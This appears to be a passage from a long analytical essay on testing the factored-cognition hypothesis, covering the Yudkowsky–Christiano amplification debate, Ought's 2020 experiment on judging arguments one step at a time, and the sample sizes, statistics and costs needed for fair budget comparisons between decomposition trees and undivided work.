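Some critics think ordinary companies have settled the matter. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to divide mental work well, yet many people who have worked in one have seen it go badly. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows contract law, but together they may write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Engineers designing a complicated product constantly explain things to each other, because the easiest way to fix a problem with one part may be to change another. If 100 people with a tenth of the time each replaced a team of ten, the project might well fail.

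Supporters reply that employees compete for budgets and promotions, whereas everyone in Ought's idealised tree is trying to help. Copies of one model could also learn a good set of rules for working together once, while a company has to train every new employee. These differences are real, but neither makes it easy to explain a problem to someone who hasn't seen it. Good intentions also don't guarantee good answers. If each worker passes on the most convincing answer she receives, a mistake may reach the top node because it was more persuasive than the other answers.

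The success of large companies doesn't settle the question in favour of decomposition either. It shows that 100 people can do more than one, but not that 100 people with 15 minutes each can do what one person does in 25 hours. Unlike the workers in a tree, employees can also spend years learning a job and ask what their work is for.

Much of the evidence from companies is about inefficiency. Suppose a team's output grew with the square root of its size, so that 100 people produced only ten times as much as one. Most of their effort would be wasted, yet output would keep growing with every person added. Complaints about meetings and misunderstandings are compatible with such a curve. Evidence counts against the hypothesis only if it shows that adding people stops helping altogether, which requires varying the number of people on the same task.

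### Yudkowsky's challenge to Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that small pieces of work would combine into a solution, however large the budget. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagines workers who know only arithmetic, are clever enough to understand algebra by the end of a day, and then stop work for good. He asks how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday analogy that would explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it.

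The workers could in principle behave like the parts of a computer, each following simple rules while the whole group runs a program that none of them understands. Yudkowsky rules this out as an answer because the thinking would then happen in the program, and the workers' good intentions would not affect the result.

Christiano replied that one obvious way to convince him was to "actually run the experiment". He hoped to find simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results, since the example they were discussing, inventing new algorithms, was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

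Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views suggest different budget curves. Yudkowsky described a network that plays Go better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. He argued that training a second network to imitate the first after a long run, and then continuing from there, wouldn't get past that point. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers. Both accepted that there is a limit but disagreed about how high it is.

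In the discussion under the post, one commenter thought it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could make any scientific progress that people can make, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as parts of a machine that none of them understood. The ten million scientists would have about 1.7 million hours in total, or more than 40,000 working weeks, so this doubt is not about equal cost. It can be tested on tasks that require people to absorb new concepts. If the doubt is correct, the curve for ten-minute workers on these tasks should level off while the curve for workers with much more time continues to rise.

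A reply in the same discussion was that a group can work with an idea too big for any one member. One person can take responsibility for condition A and another for condition B, while the others pass around a reference to "the theory that satisfies both". On this view, people can divide up anything they can write down formally, and intuition only gets them to the answer faster, without raising the limit of what a tree can do. That seems plausible for checking a finished theory but less convincing for inventing one, because someone has to think of the conditions first.

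Another comment from 2018 predicted that good demonstrations on tasks of this kind would probably come within one to two years. Two years later, the same commenter reported reasonable progress on easier questions, but said it was much slower than hoped. The missed forecast counts slightly against the hypothesis, but without budget curves, nobody could tell whether the trees had reached a limit or just needed more work.

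### Whether equal cost matters

Some supporters of decomposition think price hardly matters. Ought was willing to consider very large numbers of calls, because strategies that are too expensive to carry out directly become useful once machine learning automates the work. A developer who trains a model to imitate a tree pays for the tree only during training. If 100,000 training examples cost $5 each and the finished model answers 100 million questions, the trees add half a cent per answer. Some users may also accept a higher price for answers built from steps that people can check.

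The opposing view is that nobody will use a method that costs far more than its rivals. Yudkowsky could accept a slowdown of around 20 times but not a million times, because other AI projects would get ahead. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. These limits apply to the approach as a whole, so the tree itself can be very expensive if the model that imitates it is cheap to run and the training examples are affordable.

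Examples may not be affordable. The tree of 10,101 people described earlier would cost about $131,000 at $52 an hour, so 1,000 examples would cost $131 million. With iterated amplification, each example takes one person 15 minutes, or about $13 of human time, so 1,000 examples would cost $13,000.

Equal cost still matters here, because the same $13,000 would pay for 250 hours of expert work on undivided tasks, and a model trained on the experts' answers might be better. The fair comparison therefore depends on what the tree is for.

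| Purpose of the tree | What it has to do | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Produce training examples | Give better answers than the model it will train | A model trained on other examples of the same total cost |
| Answer one valuable question | Give the best answer that the budget can buy | Undivided work on the same budget |
| Test the hypothesis | Match undivided work at some budget | Undivided work at every budget up to the largest |

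People who dismiss equal-cost comparisons are usually talking about what a decomposition tree can achieve, while those who insist on them are talking about how much of the budget it uses. Plotting accuracy against budget for the tree and the baseline provides evidence on both questions, because the horizontal distance between the two curves gives the overhead factor at each level of accuracy.

In the invented example, the single worker gets 40% of the questions right for $1 and 60% for $10. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget between the tested points, Tree A needs about $6 and $40 to match those results, so its overhead factor falls from about 6 to 4. At 66% accuracy the factor is about 0.7, since Tree A needs $69 and the single worker needs $100. Tree A can therefore match the single worker's $10 result with a larger budget, but Tree B never reaches 60%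 at any tested budget, so it has no overhead factor at that level and appears unable to get there by spending more.

### Curves that would count for or against the hypothesis

The table below assumes that the trees use their budgets and that each worker sees only one node.

| Tree's curve | Undivided work's curve | Bearing on the hypothesis | Bearing on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Levels off at a lower accuracy | Strong support | The tree is better value above the budget where the curves cross |
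| Keeps rising | Stays higher at every budget | Some support | Undivided work is better value |
| Rises no faster than a vote or several small trees | Any shape | Neither | No reason to divide the task |
| Levels off at a low accuracy, with practised workers and several strategies | Keeps rising | Evidence against | Undivided work is better value |
| Levels off, with novices or only one strategy | Any shape | Neither | Enlarging this tree is a waste |
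| Close to 100% from the start | Close to 100% from the start | Neither, because the tasks are too easy | The cheaper method is better value |

People are most likely to disagree about the second row. Suppose a tree rises from 20% to 50% while undivided work rises from 60% to 80%. The extra pieces of work clearly help, but the tree is still less accurate than undivided work was on the smallest budget. Support for the hypothesis becomes much stronger if the tree later passes 60% and then 80%, even if it needs 100 times the budget. The tree should also pass the accuracy of an unassisted worker, because otherwise the small pieces together achieve no more than one of them could alone.

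The fourth row counts against the strong version of the hypothesis even if it holds for only one kind of task, because that version covers every cognitive problem. It would be much weaker evidence against a practical claim about particular tasks. Trees might keep improving at searching long documents but level off at inventing new concepts, and one combined curve would hide both results. Researchers should therefore plot each kind of task separately and decide in advance how large a gain per tenfold increase in budget will count as a rise.

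## What small samples can show, and what a large enough study would cost

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues; Ought, January 2020) is the human experiment that comes closest to a budget curve. It tested the same claims with trees of three depths, and accuracy rose with depth from 55% to 65% to 69%. With only 49 trees, the last rise could easily be chance. The deepest trees also used the most work.

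### Judging an argument one step at a time

An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations to rebut each step. The judges saw single steps and never the full review, so they divided up the work of checking an argument that the first expert had written.

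At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim with its quotations. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average. At least four people judged each step and gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the claim or subclaim was true.

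Ought reduced the judgments on each step to one number by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if its number exceeded a threshold, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought calls this a weakest-link rule.

The rule makes sense for catching dishonest arguments, because one bad step is enough to invalidate them. It also makes larger trees stricter, because each extra step gives judges another chance to reject a true claim.

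The percentile also matters. At depth 2, Ought used the 1st percentile, which is almost the same as the lowest judgment. Suppose each judge independently has a 5% chance of giving a sound step a very low probability. The step then fails about 19% of the time with four judges and about 46% of the time with twelve. Adding judges under this rule makes a true claim more likely to fail, whereas adding voters usually makes a majority vote more reliable.

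### Settings chosen after the results

Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth. It looked for the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgments per tree | 16.9 | 7.0 | 31.7 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
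| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The 2,722 judgments cover the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step, but the verdicts at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees. Ought also reports 18.86 judgments per step at depth 0, which looks like a typing error because 826 divided by 49 is 16.86.

The depth-0 results suggest how much the choice of settings can inflate a method's accuracy. Judges at that depth had no basis for judging the claims. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick "true" or "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right. The fitted settings still produced an accuracy of 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Only two claims were accepted under those settings, and both were true.

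Results at greater depth also depended on the settings. Ought lists three combinations of percentile and threshold, with accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. This 12-point range is more than twice the gain from depth 1 to depth 2. When many settings are tried, one can score well by chance. If 20 unrelated settings were each right 60% of the time, the best would score about 73% on average in a sample of 49 trees. Ought's settings were related, which weakens the effect, but Ought tried far more than 20. Choosing the settings on separate trees would remove the problem, as it would for the size of a vote baseline.

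The small sample probably supports one of Ought's conclusions, that judges who see single steps can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. At depth 2, ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. If the verdicts were unrelated to the truth, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 0.2% of the time, before allowing for the choice of settings. This result does not show whether the judges do better with a bigger budget.

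### The experiment as a budget comparison

Depth 1 used the fewest judgments of any condition. It used less than half as many as depth 0, yet its accuracy was about ten points higher, so extra judging can't explain the difference. The likely explanation is the quotations, which came from experts who had read the whole review. The experts' hours should also count toward the budget, but Ought doesn't report them.

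A depth-2 tree used about 32 judgments per claim, 4.5 times as many as the seven or so used at depth 1. Ought never ran the equal-cost baseline, which would have been depth 1 with about 32 judgments per claim. A larger panel might have helped, because judges disagreed widely about the same step, but it couldn't have supplied context that was missing from the quotations the judges read. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and in the quotations supporting it the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

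Accuracy was 34 of 49 claims at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, a gain of only 4.7 percentage points. If the two samples were independent, the 95% interval would run from −14 to +23 points. Counting the two trees missing at depth 2 as wrong would cut the gain to 2 points.

### Flaws that Ought listed

Ought published a candid list of the experiment's flaws, and several of them favoured depth 2:

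- The same expert wrote the claim and the argument, with instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best.
- These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment.
- Judges who compared a claim with its subclaims could see up to 600 characters, against 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was boilerplate.

Other flaws could have pushed the results either way. If experts were worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, judges could have been detecting weak advocacy. Ought had no preregistered plan, did not fix the number of judgments per step and changed the instructions slightly during the experiment. Many people judged several steps of the same tree, so some knew more than they were supposed to when judging a single step. Ought asked judges whether this had affected them and excluded the judgments of those who said it had.

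Ought also looked at individual mistakes. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false rejections. More judges would do little to prevent these rejections, so a bigger budget might be better spent on checking the experts' work.

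Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). Wei Dai, a frequent participant in AI alignment discussions, commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and that Ought had talked about doing more. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Nobody replied under the post. The lack of a follow-up is little evidence of whether decomposition works, because the published experiment was too small to give either an encouraging or a discouraging result about depth.

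### What counts as one observation

An experiment samples a few tasks from the many it could have used, and its accuracy depends partly on which ones it happened to get. The standard error measures this luck. For a method that is right with probability p on n independent tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 69% and n = 49, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. About 95% of sample accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks because n is under a square root.

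This simple margin becomes unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. When every answer is right, the formula gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this, or a simple Bayesian one. For depth 2, the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 80%. For depth 0, where both accepted claims were true, it runs from 34% to 100%.

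The n in these formulas is the number of trees, because each tree yields one verdict. Using the 1,552 judgments instead would shrink the margin from 13 points to 2, as if Ought had tested 1,552 separate claims. Judgments on the same tree share a claim and often quotations, so an unlucky choice of quotation can mislead all the judges who see it.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations from each source and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 32 judgments in each tree had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 10.3, and the 1,552 judgments would estimate the average judgment as precisely as about 151 independent ones.

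Tasks can share a source too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When every problem came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. When the problems were ten variants each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The loss of information depends on how alike the tasks are. Forty programming tasks from just two software projects still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Ought did well to use a different review for every tree, since ten claims about each of five reviews would have given a sample of the same size but probably less information.

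Researchers often ignore this in evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled once he accounted for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

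Human judges add another kind of dependence. Ought thanked nine participants by name for contributing many hours, and judges tended to believe claims, including false ones. A trusting judge who works on dozens of trees biases all of their results in the same direction, and adding more trees for the same judge doesn't average this out. Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving each judge an equal share of work under every method, so that each judge's bias mostly cancels in the comparison. They should also recruit more judges and calculate intervals that account for the sampling of both judges and trees.

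### How many trees a comparison needs

Suppose that one method is right 65% of the time and another 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, which they call 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. For each method they then need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (gap)²

trees. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V measures how noisy the comparison is. If each method gets its own trees, V = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.4375, and n is about 1,375 trees per method, or 2,750 in all.

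Trying both methods on the same trees, with different judges, makes the required experiment much smaller. Claims that both methods get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. V becomes the share of trees on which exactly one method is right, minus the square of the gap. If that share is a quarter, V = 0.25 − 0.0025 and about 780 trees are enough. In such a sample, typically only the better method would be right on 117 trees and only the other on 78. The saving depends on the two methods tending to fail on the same claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 44% of the trees and the experiment would still need 1,375 trees, although both methods would use the same ones.

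The table assumes disagreement on a quarter of the trees, 32 judgments per tree and five minutes per judgment. Ought doesn't say how long a judgment took, so the actual time could easily be half or double the hours shown.

| True accuracies | Separate trees, per method | Same trees for both methods | Hours of judging per method, same trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 70% | 1,375 | 780 | 2,100 |
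| 65% and 75% | 325 | 190 | 510 |
| 65% and 85% | 70 | 40 | 110 |

Ought used the same claims at every depth, so its data allow a paired analysis, but 49 trees are only enough to detect a gap of about 20 points or more. If the true gain from depth 1 to depth 2 were 5 points and the depths disagreed on a quarter of the trees, an experiment of this size would detect the gain about 11% of the time. Any significant gain it found would be an overestimate, because the measured difference has to reach about 14 points to count as significant.

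Counting unfinished trees as wrong also keeps the pairs intact. If researchers have to exclude a tree because of a technical fault, they should drop it for both methods.

### The price of one pair of points

In October 2019, Ought reported that over 60 participants were spending more than 150 hours a week on its experiments. At 150 hours a week, judging 780 depth-2 trees would take 14 weeks. A fair comparison also needs 32 judgments per claim for the depth-1 version, which would take another 14 weeks. At the $52 an hour used earlier, the 4,200 hours of judging would cost about $216,000. The original 2,722 judgments, at the same five minutes each, come to only 227 hours. Someone would also have to read 780 reviews and write the arguments and rebuttals.

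That price covers one point on the tree's curve and one on the baseline's, both at a single budget. Measuring the tree and its baseline at 7, 32 and 144 judgments per claim would take about 24,000 hours, or three years at Ought's pace, and cost about $1.2 million. Ought (2018) had described its reading and relay sessions as exploratory, meant to refine its methods rather than to provide substantial evidence, and at these costs a small laboratory was far from running a study that could provide it.

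To spend less, experimenters could look for large gains by comparing budgets that differ by a factor of 20 or more. They could also stop early if the difference becomes clear, provided they fix the stopping rule beforehand. Hiring fewer judges per step is riskier because the size of the panel is part of the method, so the accuracy of a tree with two judges per step is weak evidence of how accurate a tree with seven would be.

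### What changes with model workers

Using language models instead of human workers removes almost all of the wage cost. The 13-node tree from the earlier example costs 35 cents, so 780 trees cost about $270, and adding a baseline with the same budget doubles that. Measuring both curves at budgets of 5, 17, 53 and 161 calls would cost roughly $7,600.

Repetition is also easier with models, because a model can run the same tree ten times, while a person who has judged a claim can't judge it afresh. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap between two models falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model to 7.5 points with ten. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can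 help a lot.

However, repetition can only improve precision so far. In Miller's example, the smallest detectable gap would still be about 6.6 points even with infinitely many answers per question, because the 198 questions are only a sample. Running ten copies of every tree also costs ten times as much, and spending the same amount on ten times as many different tasks would always give a more precise result. Repetition is the better choice only when new tasks are scarce or expensive.

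Good tasks are often expensive to produce. Bowyer and colleagues mention a collection of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a set of about 300 problems that took more than 60 expert mathematicians to write. A decomposition experiment needs tasks that are too hard for one node but have answers someone can check, so the expense shifts from paying people to work on the tasks to paying people to write them.

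Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make scores noisier. In a tree with votes, it would also remove the benefit of voting, because voters that always give the same answer can't correct each other.

Using models as workers avoids the problem of judges remembering other steps, because each call starts with an empty context. But all the nodes then share one model's biases. Running a thousand trees can show precisely how well that model works in a tree, but it reveals little about other models. To support a general claim about decomposition, researchers have to repeat the comparison with several models, and the number of models then limits how precise the general estimate can be.

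### Reporting rules and human baselines

The claim-tree experiment lacked information that several recent guidelines recommend reporting. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, researchers would state how they chose the number of tasks and runs, how small a difference they could have detected, which analyses they planned in advance, and how they handled multiple comparisons and decisions to stop early.

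Comparing a tree with an expert on the same budget requires people, even if models do all the work in the tree, so the human baseline can become the weakest part of an otherwise large study. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, developers should describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline and how the conditions differed from the model's, or explain why there is no human baseline. The standard covers a narrow field, but readers of any tree experiment need the same details to tell a strong expert from an unmotivated volunteer.

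*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends registering the reasons for excluding participants before the trial, recording how many people drop out at each stage, and testing participants' skill before assigning them to groups. A skill test would have helped with Ought's relay, where nobody knew which players could have solved the problems alone. Experimenters who know each person's skill beforehand can balance it between the tree and baseline groups, and so need fewer people for the same precision.

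### Small samples in recent model studies

Some studies still use small samples, even with cheap workers. Kim and colleagues gave each configuration of agents 50 to 100 tasks on four of their benchmarks, but only 20 on the two they used to test their 45% rule, because each task was expensive to run.

With 20 tasks, each task is worth 5 points, and a system that succeeds half the time has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The usual formula for this margin is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 19 successes out of 20, it gives a range of 85% to 105%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. Kim and colleagues also compared the single agent with the best of four teams. Even if all five systems were equally good, the highest-scoring team would usually beat the single agent by chance.

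Their rule predicted the direction of the gain in 15 of 16 cases. Yang and Shi simulated tests of that size and found that the rule would get 74% of the directions right on average if gains fell steeply as single agents improved, and 60% if they didn't fall at all. It scored 15 or more in 4% of the simulations with the decline and 1% of those without it. The result favours the rule somewhat, but such a high score was unlikely under either assumption, so the simulation may leave out something about the original test.

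Yang and Shi's own study was much larger, with 50 tasks and three runs of each for every combination of model and type of customer service. They calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks, so they didn't treat three runs of one task as three independent tasks. They estimated that the gain from a team fell by 4 points for every 10 points a single agent improved, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 7, so their main question remained open.

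A simulation run beforehand gave the design a 94% chance of detecting a fall of 3 points for every 10, but it allowed only for chance in which tasks were drawn. The combinations of model and domain also differed for reasons unrelated to the tasks, and the variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times the value used in the simulation. The main analysis also had only 12 combinations instead of the planned 18. Each combination counted as a single observation for this question, so the study had 12 data points despite its 7,950 conversations. More models and more kinds of task would have narrowed the interval, but more conversations would hardly have helped.

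Yang and Shi also tested the team on two combinations with its normal token limit and with a quarter of it. The larger budget raised the team's success rate by 9 to 15 points and cut the share of conversations that ran out of tokens from 98% to 45% in one case and 31% in the other. The team's deficit against the single agent shrank from 27 to 22 points and from 24 to 16. But with 150 conversations per condition, both changes were within the margin of error, so a fourfold increase in budget was too small to show whether the team was catching up.
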